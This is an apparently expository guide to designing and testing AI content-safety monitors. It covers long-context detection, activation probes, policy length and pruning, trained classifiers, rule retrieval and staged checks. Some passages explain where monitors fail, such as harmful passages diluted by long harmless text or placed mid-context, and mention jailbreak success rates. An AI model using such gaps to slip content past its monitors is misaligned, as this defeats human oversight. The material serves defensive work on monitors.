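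Some prompted monitors miss no more harmful requests in prompts of close to a million tokens than in short ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of the requests sat inside software code, in prompts of nearly the maximum length that Gemini accepts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of the requests in short prompts and 6.06% of those in long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and 13.42%. The smaller Flash Lite missed 11.37% and 55.41%.

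The long set used different requests from the short set, so the slight improvements by Flash and Pro are weak evidence that longer input helps detection. Each request also appeared at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, never deep in the middle, where Martin and Roger found detection weakest. Placement may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The tasks also differ, and a direct request for an attack may be easier to spot among code than one dangerous step in an agent's work.

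Kramár and colleagues mainly studied activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal state a model computes while processing the user's input. A probe learns its rule in training, so it doesn't need a specification in the context alongside the content. Harmless text can still dilute the signal from a harmful passage. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose harmful tokens score 2, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above 0. A 200-token harmful passage in a 400-token message gives an average of 0.5, so the probe flags it. The same passage in a 40,000-token report gives −0.985, so the probe misses it. In their experiments, the averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

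Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents harmless tokens from lowering the result, but each extra token adds another chance of a stray high score. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 43.97% of the long harmless inputs. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further work takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window, then uses the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.23% of long harmless inputs, even though it was trained without long inputs.

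Training on long inputs is another remedy. A probe that weights tokens by attention across the whole input missed 87.88% of long attacks after training on short text, and 1.34% after training that included long text. Including long text made training cost 22 times as much. ServiceNow's guard model *AprielGuard* (2025) was trained on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens.

The benefit of training on long inputs may not carry over from one kind of harm to another. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts containing synthetic one-line attacks. Its recall improved greatly on a very similar test, but the change on the firewall transcripts was not statistically significant. Long training examples are therefore a reason to shortlist a guard for testing.

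### Setting a usable length

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models, when tested on benchmarks such as RULER and NoLiMa, generally make effective use of far less context than their advertised windows. How much context a monitor can use effectively depends on the operator's rules, content and tolerance for misses, so published results can only narrow the range of likely values.

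The operator should first fix the configuration the monitor will run with, including its specification, threshold and reasoning settings, and write down the required recall and the highest acceptable false positive rate. Choosing these two targets after seeing the results makes it tempting to accept whatever the monitor achieves.

The test items should come from the operator's own policy area, with harmful passages about as long as the shortest ones the monitor needs to catch. A test with 1,000-token passages would overstate the usable input length for a 200-token passage, because longer passages are easier to detect in the same amount of surrounding text. The operator then surrounds each passage with harmless text resembling real traffic, at several lengths up to the full window and at five positions from start to end. Harmless items need testing at the same lengths, because a limit on recall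 alone would miss a rise in false positives. In tests by Chen and colleagues, NVIDIA's NemotronGuardV3 wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless items at 256 words and about 46% at 32,768.

If the required recall is 90% and each combination of length and position has 200 harmful items, catching exactly 180 is weak evidence that a monitor meets the requirement, since one slightly below it would often do as well. A pass mark of 188 is safer, because a monitor with a true recall of 90% would reach it only about 3% of the time. However, a monitor with a true recall of 94% would fail about 40% of the time, so after a near miss the operator should test more items before rejecting that length.

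The usable length is the longest one at which the monitor passes at every position, provided it also passes at every shorter length tested. The shorter lengths matter because detection can fall and then recover as the input grows, as it did for NemotronGuardV2. The table gives invented results for the 8,192-token guard model with 500 tokens of rules and a 512-token reserve. The total length includes the rules and the reserve, so the usable length can replace W in the budget formula.

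| Total length | Room for content | Start | 25% | Middle | 75% | End | Average recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,048 | 1,036 | 196 | 195 | 194 | 195 | 197 | 97.7% |
| 4,096 | 3,084 | 195 | 192 | 190 | 191 | 196 | 96.4% |
| 6,144 | 5,132 | 193 | 184 | 177 | 181 | 194 | 92.9% |
| 8,192 | 7,180 | 188 | 160 | 142 | 151 | 189 | 83.0% |

The columns from "Start" to "End" show how many of the 200 harmful passages the monitor caught at each position. If the false positive rate is also acceptable, the usable length is 4,096 tokens, half the window. At 6,144 tokens, the monitor caught only 177 of the 200 passages in the middle (88.5%), although the average is above 90%.

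Readers can roughly repeat this exercise with the averages Chen and colleagues published, but without the check on positions. If recall must be at least 80%, the usable length among those in the first table is 4,096 words for gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard, 1,024 for Qwen3Guard-Gen in its strict setting, and 256 for WildGuard. Eight of the 15 configurations have recall below 80% even at 256 words. Lowering the requirement to 70% extends the usable length of gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard to 16,384 words.

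Testing a small guard model this way is cheap, but testing a frontier model is expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, testing 200 items in five positions at 800,000 tokens would cost about $16,000 for input alone. It makes sense to start with the shortest length and stop at the first clear failure, because no result at a greater length can change the answer. The operator should repeat the test whenever the model, its settings or the specification changes.

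In the running case, reducing the total length from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens raises the number of calls from 6 to 14 but the tokens read only from 44,000 to 49,600. With 3,000 tokens of rules, the same reduction adds far more calls and tokens. Even if the usable length stayed at 4,096, only 584 tokens would remain for content in each call. Checking the report would then take 104 calls and 372,600 tokens, compared with 9 calls and 68,600 tokens when the monitor uses its whole window.

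## Deciding how long and detailed the rules should be

If the operator in the running case could shorten the rules from 3,000 tokens to 500, checking the report within the guard model's usable length would take 14 calls instead of 104. It is hard to know which 2,500 tokens to cut, because some clauses settle cases that the monitor would otherwise get wrong, some only take up room, and some make the verdicts worse.

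### What extra detail adds

A rule that reads "no investment advice" leaves the monitor to work out what counts as advice. A definition can settle whether the rule covers a newsletter that recommends a certain share to all its readers. An exception can stop the monitor from flagging a news story about a broker's recommendation. A borderline example helps when the boundary is easier to recognise than to describe.

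In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) measured how much such detail contributes. Their system checks programmers' prompts to AI coding agents for passwords, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the monitor. The monitor is the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, and its policy is 106 lines long (about 1,200 tokens), with eight categories, criteria for each decision and 12 examples. They tested the monitor on the same 927 prompts with this policy, with a one-line instruction instead, and with Wikipedia text as long as the policy.

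| Text in place of the policy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (the full policy) | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| One-line instruction | 60.1% | 1.6% |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 59.2% | 13.8% |

The policy raised recall by 36 points over the one-line instruction. Irrelevant text of the same length did not raise it, so the gain came from what the policy contains. The irrelevant text also produced more than eight times as many false alarms as the one-line instruction. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, harmless text around the content mostly pushed guards towards "safe", so irrelevant text may cause opposite errors depending on whether it is placed among the rules or around the content.

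Some of the false alarms in the 13.8% figure could be failed replies, because PolicyGuard blocks a prompt whenever the model's reply arrives too late or the software can't parse it. The false positive rate also leaves out harmless prompts that the monitor sends for human review. With the one-line instruction, the monitor's accuracy was 64.6%, although its recall and false positive rate would imply about 83%. Review decisions probably account for much of the gap, so the 1.6% false positive rate may understate how often the short prompt got in the way of harmless work. Wikipedia text is also a crude stand-in for an unnecessary rule, which looks much more like something the monitor should apply.

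### The 400-to-600-token guideline

The best policy length for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model is 400 to 600 tokens, or a page to a page and a half, according to *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a tutorial that lists OpenAI's user guide for the model among its references. The model can still give reasonable output with a policy of about 10,000 tokens.

The tutorial cites only "early testing" as the basis for the range. It gives no accuracy figures for different lengths and doesn't say whether the range applies equally to both sizes of the model. It recommends experimenting, because no single length suits everyone. Park and colleagues used a policy at least twice the recommended length, and it worked well on the smaller model. They didn't try a 500-token version, which might have done as well or better. The range is a sensible target for a first draft, but it doesn't justify deleting a clause that demonstrably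 helps.

A page is enough for a fairly complete rule. The tutorial's template has an instruction, definitions, lists of what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short examples. The template in LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) is similar, with three key terms, five entries in each list and four examples. The tutorial also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which make a rule longer and less clear.

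Several short policies can replace one long policy when the subject is broad. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* has a separate policy for each of six risks to teenagers, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. The developer picks the policy that matches the risk.

Putting several policies into the same call makes the task harder for the model. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% on "multi-policy accuracy", the smaller version scored 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

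A text counts as correctly classified only if the model's labels are right under every policy supplied. If errors under different policies were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to an accuracy of about 86% per policy with five policies, 93% with ten and 96% with twenty. OpenAI does not say how many policies it supplied or give a single-policy score on the same texts, so an operator can't work out from the 46.3% how much accuracy the model loses when it reads several policies together.

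How much strict scoring matters depends on what the operator does with the verdict. If every violation leads to the same block, a monitor that names the wrong rule still gets the content blocked. If each rule leads to a different action, such as a warning for one and a call to the emergency services for another, the strict score is closer to what the operator needs to know.

### Rules that modify other rules

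Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested what happens when the rules in a policy interact. Their benchmark has 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- L0 policies contain independent rules. Some of them settle a point in the conversation, and others merely concern the same topic.
- L1 policies add exceptions, which can waive a violation, and conditional rules, which can turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. A question about location data, for instance, may trigger a requirement for written consent.
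- L2 policies express rules of all these kinds in an invented vocabulary, so a model has to learn the concepts from the policy itself.

For each conversation, the model must list every rule that the chatbot violated, typically about six. Zhang and colleagues compare this list with the correct one at four thresholds, τ = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If the correct list has G rules, the model passes at threshold τ if it misses at most (1 − τ) × G rules and wrongly adds at most (1 − τ) × G. With six violated rules, the two lower thresholds each allow one miss and one wrong addition, and the two higher ones allow neither. The model's score for a conversation is the share of thresholds it passes, so a perfect list scores 100%, a list with one miss, one wrong addition or both scores 50%, and anything worse scores 0%. The rule matching rate is the average score over all conversations.

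Zhang and colleagues had the models read the whole policy at once, then judge one rule at a time. The table shows the rule-matching rates for GPT-5.5, the best model overall in the main test, and for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. The token counts cover the conversation and the full policy.

| Level | Rules per policy | Tokens per case | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, single rules | Safeguard-120B, whole policy | Safeguard-120B, single rules |
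|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L0 | 16.1 | 1,600 | 70.7% | 64.5% | 56.8% | 65.3% |
| L1 | 28.7 | 2,800 | 56.8% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 64.7% |
| L2 | 33.0 | 4,300 | 32.9% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Average | | | 54.2% | 55.5% | 23.6% | 52.4% |

Judging rules one at a time more than doubled the guard model's average score, from 23.6% to 52.4%. Most of the improvement came from policies with exceptions and conditions, so it doesn't show that shorter prompts are better in general. The guard model gained 8.5 points on independent rules and 52.6 points on L1 policies, which brought its L1 score almost level with its score on independent rules.

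The single-rule test also helped the models in a way that a shorter prompt alone would not. Zhang and colleagues organised the relevant policy context in advance, so the model didn't have to work out which exceptions and conditions affected which rule. The guard model could evidently apply an exception once someone had matched it to its rule, but failed when it had to do the matching itself across nearly 30 rules. An operator who builds a monitor with one call per rule would have to do this organising too.

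GPT-5.5's average barely changed when it judged rules one at a time, but its score rose by 13 points on L1 policies and fell by 6 points on independent rules. Perhaps the other rules in a policy help a strong model determine how narrowly each one applies.

These results suggest that 10,000 tokens may be too high for some policies. The L1 policies use the same conversations as the L0 policies and are only about 1,200 tokens longer, yet the guard model scored 45 points lower on them. A policy can be well under 10,000 tokens and still have too many interacting clauses for the monitor to handle. However, listing every violated rule is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, so the drop should be smaller for a monitor that only blocks or allows.

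The mistakes also differ by level. With independent rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking what the rule covered. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a claim that the chatbot had attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own. With exceptions, models tended to rely on one phrase that seemed to fit and overlook parts of the conversation that ruled the exception out. They then excused a real violation or reported the exception itself as violated. In the L2 policies, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a conditional rule as violated instead of using it to judge another rule.

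More reasoning helps with this kind of policy. Raising GPT-5.5 from low to very high reasoning effort made little difference on independent rules but added 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2. A specification with many exceptions therefore needs more of the context window, both for its own text and for the reserve for reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues used a different AI model to write the policies for each level, so some of the decline between levels may reflect differences in writing. They also have no scores for people doing the same task. Developers have released models stronger than GPT-5.5 since the tests, but an operator who runs gpt-oss-safeguard is using the model in the table.

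### A guard model trained on long policies

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with many more rules. Its guard model checks records of AI agents' work, and some user requests, against a policy in the prompt. The largest version of the model has only eight billion parameters. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, it correctly judged whether there was any violation in 88.40% of cases and named exactly the right rules in 77.20%. Across policies of all lengths, the figures were 89.50% and 77.10%.

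The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because AdaGuard's task is easier in one respect. Half of its 1,000 test cases contain no violation, and for these the correct answer is an empty list. The published rates imply that AdaGuard correctly cleared 484 of the 500 harmless cases and named exactly the right rules in 287 of the 500 cases with violations, or 57%. By the same calculation, OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 named exactly the right rules in 47% of the cases with violations. It also wrongly flagged 208 of the harmless cases, so much of AdaGuard's overall lead comes from raising fewer false alarms.

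Training probably explains the steady results. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on 10,939 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. They shuffled the rules, renamed them and added relevant rules that the agent had not broken. They also changed permissions or exceptions while keeping the agent's actions the same, so the model had to read the policy to get the answer right. The guard model they started from, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, scored 58.90% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's figures also support this explanation. Its 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model scored 32.5% on the multi-policy test, 14 points below the version trained to apply written policies.

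But neither comparison measures tolerance for long policies alone. Qwen3Guard-Gen is built around a fixed list of harms, so much of AdaGuard's improvement may come from learning to use a supplied policy at all. Feng and colleagues did not test which parts of the training mattered. Their long and short policies also come with different cases, and the cases with long policies may be easier for other reasons.

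AdaGuard also lost its advantage over GPT-5.2 when tested on a different dataset. Its accuracy was 13 points higher than GPT-5.2's on test cases from the same dataset as its training cases. On DynaBench, a separate collection of conversations and user-defined rules, AdaGuard scored 76.80% and GPT-5.2 scored 83.06%. Training probably explains part of AdaGuard's success with long policies, but operators shouldn't expect that success to carry over fully to unfamiliar rules. Anyone considering such a model should test it on their own policy at its full length.

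### How fine the distinctions should be

Adding detail to the rules can stop helping even when the prompt has room for it. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a policy into predicates, which are simple statements such as "the user's request is harmful" or "the model refused". A language model estimates the probability that each predicate is true, one at a time. A logic program then combines the probabilities under the policy's rules and recommends whether to keep the chatbot's answer, rewrite it or answer more helpfully.

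Chatterji and colleagues wrote four versions of one policy and tested them on 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. With 4 predicates, the chatbot's final answers gave harmful help on 2.0% of the unsafe prompts and needlessly refused or limited 16.4% of the safe ones. With 8 predicates the rates were 1.5% and 16.0%, and with 16 they were 0.5% and 14.4%. Increasing the number to 24 left both rates unchanged and made each check about two seconds slower.

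The differences are small. The improvement from 4 predicates to 16 amounts to three unsafe prompts and five safe ones. Only one harmful answer was left, so the test had almost no room to show a further gain, and a harder test might have shown a benefit from the extra predicates. But the system judges each predicate separately, so finer distinctions can't distract the model from one another as they might in a single long prompt. If they bring no measurable benefit even then, an operator needs a good reason to add them to an in-prompt specification.

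### Shortening a wordy rule

Policies written for employees often explain the company's motives, repeat the main point and leave room for judgement. Suppose the running case's operator has this rule about investment advice:

> Content should generally not include investment advice or other material that a reader could regard as advice on what to do with their money. This includes direct or indirect advice about shares, bonds, funds, cryptocurrencies, pensions and any other investment product. Content that recommends buying, selling or holding a particular investment is usually not acceptable, especially where it takes account of the user's own circumstances, such as age, income, savings or goals. General educational information about how investments work is normally fine, provided that it does not amount to advice. News reports and historical discussion may also mention investments without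 advising anybody. Reviewers should consider the context and, if in doubt, whether a reasonable person would regard the content as investment advice.

A shorter version keeps a definition, a test, an exception and two borderline cases:

> Investment advice means recommending that someone buy, sell or hold a specific investment. Flag content if its author gives investment advice, whether to one person or to readers in general. Do not flag content that only reports another person's advice without endorsing it. For example, flag "At your age, I'd move the pension into the Alder Bond Fund", but do not flag "Bond funds tend to fluctuate less than share funds, so some people prefer them near retirement."

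If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, which is roughly right for plain English, the rule shrinks from about 250 tokens to about 100. Twelve rules shortened the same way would go from 3,000 tokens to 1,200. If the small guard model's usable length stayed at 4,096 tokens, checking the report would then take 19 calls instead of 104.

Most of the deleted text could never change a verdict, such as the sentence about the company's responsibilities. Other cuts do change the rule. Under the long version, a recommendation is "usually" unacceptable, "especially" when it is personal, so it is unclear whether a newsletter's advice to all its readers breaks the rule. Under the short version, it does. The long version also seems to cover advice about whole classes of investment, such as moving one's savings from shares into bonds. The short version allows such advice because it covers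 only recommendations of a specific investment. The person responsible for the policy should decide on these changes, rather than whoever is trimming the prompt.

The operator should then run both versions on labelled examples of everything that the edit might have affected:

- advice about pensions, cryptocurrencies and the other products that the long version named
- recommendations addressed to readers in general
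- advice about a class of investment, with labels that match the decision about scope
- news reports that quote a recommendation, some endorsing it and some not
- ordinary teaching material about finance
- content that falls under neighbouring rules, such as a rule against fraud

Neighbouring rules belong on the list because a clause can affect verdicts on other subjects. When Park and colleagues removed the definition of prompt injection from their policy, recall fell by 46.8 points, although prompt injections made up only about 28% of the sensitive prompts in their full dataset. Unless the mix in this test was very different, the monitor must also have missed many passwords and confidential documents that it had caught before.

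Rewriting the rules as structured data needs a separate test. When Park and colleagues converted their policy to JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, recall fell from 96.5% to 92.7% and the false positive rate fell from 3.0% to 1.3%.

OpenAI supplies a set of labelled examples for each policy in its teen safety pack and tells developers to run the matching set before releasing any change to the prompt. Operators need to test their own policies the same way, because a shortened rule can look equivalent to its author and still produce different verdicts.

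### Removing clauses until the verdicts get worse

Operators can also use labelled examples to decide when to stop cutting the rules. They remove one clause, rerun the monitor on the examples, and restore the clause only if the verdicts get worse.

Some verdicts will change by chance, because many models don't give the same answer every time. Running the unchanged policy twice shows how common this is. After that, the operator needs to compare only the verdicts that changed. Suppose removing a clause makes nine correct verdicts wrong and one wrong verdict correct. If the clause made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and nine or more of the ten would be for the worse only about 1% of the time, so the clause should stay. If removing it makes four verdicts wrong and two correct, a result at least that bad would happen by chance about a third of the time, so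 the operator needs more examples before drawing a conclusion.

Operators also need to count misses and false alarms separately and scale both counts to real traffic. On the service described earlier, with 100 harmful messages among 100,000 a day, a clause might raise recall by five points and the false positive rate by half a point. Removing it would let through five more harmful messages a day and prevent about 500 false alarms. Most operators would delete the clause if it covered spam, but they would probably keep it for threats of violence and pay reviewers to handle the false alarms.

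The test works only if the labelled set contains cases that depend on each clause. In a random sample of 1,000 messages from that service, about one would be harmful, so nearly every clause would seem useless. A better set has perhaps 30 cases for each clause, half on each side of the line it draws, along with ordinary harmless messages for measuring false alarms. The cases should be about as long as the pieces the monitor will read in use. If nobody can think of a case in which a clause would change the verdict, the operator can reasonably delete it without a test.

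If two clauses cover the same case, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may cause the monitor to miss it. The operator should therefore delete one clause at a time and test the next deletion on the policy that remains. The operator should also test a rule and its exceptions as a unit, since an exception means nothing without its rule.

Testing 40 clauses on 600 examples takes 24,000 short calls. At 1,500 tokens each, the input would cost $360 at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate, and far less with a small guard model.

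New clauses can be tested the same way. Park and colleagues added only ten lines to their first draft, over three sessions totaling about 15 minutes. Their procedure was to stop once recall had improved by less than 1% in two successive rounds. This stopping rule prevents endless additions, but it ignores false alarms and never removes a clause added in an earlier round. Checking whether each added clause is still worth keeping would address both problems.

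After many rounds of editing, a policy may fit the labelled set better than it fits real traffic. To guard against this, Park and colleagues kept two sets of prompts out of the editing and ran the finished policy once on each. They also kept prompts built from the same template from appearing in both the editing and the final sets. The monitor made no mistakes on the first set of 217 prompts, but on the second set of 927, it missed 13 sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked 17 harmless ones. A perfect score on a couple of hundred examples is therefore weak evidence that the editing is finished.

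The result also applies only to the model tested. With the same policy, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86.4% of the sensitive prompts and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B caught 64.1%, compared with 96.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard. A new model may need a clause that the old one didn't, so an operator who switches models should repeat the removal test, starting from the last full version of the policy.

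## Taking rules out of the prompt

Some policies stay long after careful editing because every clause settles real cases. An operator can avoid including the full text in every call. A model can learn the rules in training, use far fewer tokens to reason about them, or read only the rules that seem relevant. The operator can also give each rule its own call, or use the full specification only for content that a low-compute first check flags as suspicious.

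### Training the rules into the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained monitors from a constitution, which here means a list of content categories rather than the 84-page document about Claude's values. The version for chemical weapons has a list of harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and a list of harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry. The harmless list helps keep the monitors from blocking everything that mentions chemicals.

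Training takes four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions for the categories on both lists, then answers them.
2. Another model filters out any refusals.
3. Further models translate and paraphrase the examples and add known kinds of jailbreak attempt.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless queries and fine-tunes one classifier for users' inputs and another for the assistant's outputs. The output classifier gives a score at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

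The finished classifiers apply the rules without the constitution in their prompts.

Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. But that version blocked far too much, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with a longer harmless list and a smaller underlying model, cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Refusals rose more on harmless chemistry questions, which are closest to the forbidden subject.

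The later version cost less than the three prompted monitors that Sharma and colleagues compared it with because training let a smaller model do the job. The trained classifiers ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the prompted monitors ran on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaving out the rules did not lower the estimated cost, because the estimate treats cached prompt text as free.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that uses 3.5% as much compute as the older design. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new design flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. They compare this with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only a small part of the drop from 0.38%. Most of the compute savings come from checking in stages, as explained later in this section.

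When a rule changes, the operator has to edit the constitution, regenerate the examples, retrain and retest. Synthetic examples avoid the wait for human labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how long that wait is at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Reaching a few thousand good labels usually takes several months. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, could match ordinary fine-tuning with 10 to 100 times fewer examples. The models still read the policy in the prompt, though, so the method reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't free up context.

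A trained monitor keeps enforcing its old rules until someone updates it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, studied posts about hostility between men and women on the social network Xiaohongshu. After a policy change altered the correct label for 20% of the posts, a fine-tuned model's average recall across four risk levels fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. A model that still applied the old policy would show about this drop, because it would keep its old success rate on the other 80% and get most of the relabelled posts wrong.

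Lu and colleagues propose using past cases in place of rules. A model summarises each post, and software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label, and a post with no close match goes to a human reviewer. After the policy change, updating the library's labels kept average recall at 82.8%, down from 83.9%. That update meant relabelling about 8,000 cases, if the change affected the library as much as the rest of the data. The fine-tuned model apparently never got the new labels, so the comparison is better evidence about keeping labels current than about the merits of precedents.

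### Compressing the reasoning

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) presents the Latent Policy Guardrail, a four-billion-parameter guard model that reasons about a policy in ten learned vectors. LPG therefore reduces the reserve R in the budget formula, but it leaves the specification S unchanged because the policy text stays in the prompt.

A model that reasons in words turns its internal state into a token at each step and takes that token as its next input. In LPG, a small network converts the state into a vector, which the model takes as its next input instead of a token. The model uses four such steps to work out what the user is trying to do and six to work out which rules apply. It then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

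Li and colleagues trained LPG on about 40,000 examples for which a larger model had written out the reasoning. The training matched LPG's internal state at the start of the verdict to the state it would have had after the full written reasoning. Without this matching, accuracy on one test fell by nearly 20 points.

LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy on two tests and took 0.75 seconds per item. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 71.1% and took 8.4 seconds when it reasoned in words. Much of LPG's lead comes from a test in which a single rule settles each case, and LPG had trained on other examples from the same collection. On a harder test, with about 14 rules per case, LPG scored 72.2% and the older guard model DynaGuard-8B 71.8%. LPG scored 68.1% on that test without its ten vectors and would have scored 73.1% with written reasoning, so the vectors provided about four-fifths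 of the accuracy gain from written reasoning with roughly a fifth of the delay. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar guard that runs 12.9 times faster than one that writes out its reasoning.

In the running case, with 3,000 tokens of rules and a usable length of 4,096, cutting R from 512 tokens to 20 would reduce the number of calls from 104 to 46 if the usable length stayed the same. However, Li and colleagues dropped training examples longer than 800 tokens, so their results give little reason to expect the same accuracy with long policies or long content.

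Vectors could in principle replace the policy text too, but the LPG experiments don't test this. The operator would presumably have to train new vectors after every change to the rules.

### Whether monitors use the rules they receive

Li and colleagues also ran a test that any operator can copy. They took items that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and ran the monitor again, so the correct verdict was now "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in words. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. In the rest, it still flagged content that no remaining rule prohibited.

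The 64% may overstate Qwen3-4B's performance. With the full policy, the model had an F1 score of 26.9%, so it missed most violations and can't have withdrawn a correct flag in 64% of all cases. Either the rate covers only items the model had flagged, or it includes items the model called safe both times. In the second case, a monitor that always answered "safe" would score 100%. DynaGuard's result is poor either way.

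When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three monitors flagged almost nothing. DynaGuard's verdicts therefore seem to depend much more on whether the prompt contains a policy than on what that policy forbids.

### Sending only the relevant rules

An operator can select rules by category before the monitor reads anything. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform where each request lists the categories to check, so a creative-writing site can turn off political filtering while a bank focuses on data leaks and fraudulent advice. This method is predictable and takes little compute, but it misses harm outside the active categories.

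Selection by search instead chooses rules based on the content. Software converts each rule and the content into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and sends the monitor the rules closest to the content. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) tried this with seven rules about computer access and seven queries. The right rule was always among the top three, and the published ranking scores imply that it came first for six queries. The test was easy because each query described the condition in one of the rules, and three rules are nearly half of a seven-rule policy.

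Search did much worse on a large collection of police regulations. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, looked for contradictions among nearly 20,000 sections of one department's policies. When given both sections, their systems recognised 73% to 89% of the contradictions. But the search put the contradicting section among the ten closest results only 57% of the time, compared with 85% for sections that repeated each other. Neither returning more results nor using keyword search helped.

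Baker and colleagues explain that embeddings measure similarity, while a contradiction is a logical relation. One rule barred narcotics officers from ever wearing uniform off duty, and another required uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither appeared in the other's top 20 matches. The 57% figure is based on only 14 contradictions, and the search compared rules with other rules rather than with content. But content can also break a rule without resembling it. For example, "At your age, I'd move the pension into the Alder Bond Fund" shares few words with a rule about investment advice.

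If the selector leaves out the right rule, the monitor may still flag the content because it looks harmful in general, as DynaGuard often did. That may catch threats of violence, but it won't catch violations of a company's own rule about naming investment products. Tests on obviously harmful content can therefore hide a bad selector. The operator should separately measure how often the selector includes the decisive clause, using labelled violations of every rule.

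The selector must also fetch any exceptions and conditions that modify a rule. If an exception is missing, the monitor raises a false alarm on content the exception allows, and if a condition that makes the rule stricter is missing, it can miss a violation. Storing each rule with its exceptions and conditions avoids both errors but makes the selected text longer.

### One rule per call

Giving each rule its own call means that no selector can leave a rule out. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, who had already matched each exception to its rule, this helped guard models far more than it helped GPT-5.5.

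Zhang and colleagues also tried letting strong models use software built for coding agents to break up the work themselves. On a sample of 900 cases, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's rule-matching rate from 55.2% to 60.4% and GPT-5.4's from 56.0% to about 58%.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a guard model with a slow mode that goes through the rules one by one within a single call. This avoids rereading the content for each rule, but all the rules stay in the context. The model also has a fast mode that answers immediately and a hybrid mode that makes a quick judgement before deciding whether to reason further. On a test in which the rules changed from case to case, the slow mode was 74% accurate, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

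### A cheap first stage

In a staged monitor, a cheap check reads everything and passes suspicious content to an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which quickly rejected most of the material and spent its computing power on the rest. The average cost per item is

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and p is the share of content that reaches the second.

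Cunningham and colleagues first built a version with two classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second classifier would use to check all traffic, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of that average. They then replaced the first classifier with an activation probe on Claude, which uses almost no extra compute. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for that traffic weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone. Testers found one serious weakness in the system over about 1,700 hours.

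The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only sends content for another look, but the second stage never sees the harmful items it misses. If each of the two stages catches 95% of the harmful items it receives, the system catches about 90%. Baker and colleagues built a staged version of their search in which 94.5% of the related pairs reached the first model. That model forwarded 74.2% of them to the second model, which correctly labelled 67.4% of the pairs it received. The staged search therefore found 47% of the related pairs overall, compared with 80% when the same system received the pairs directly.

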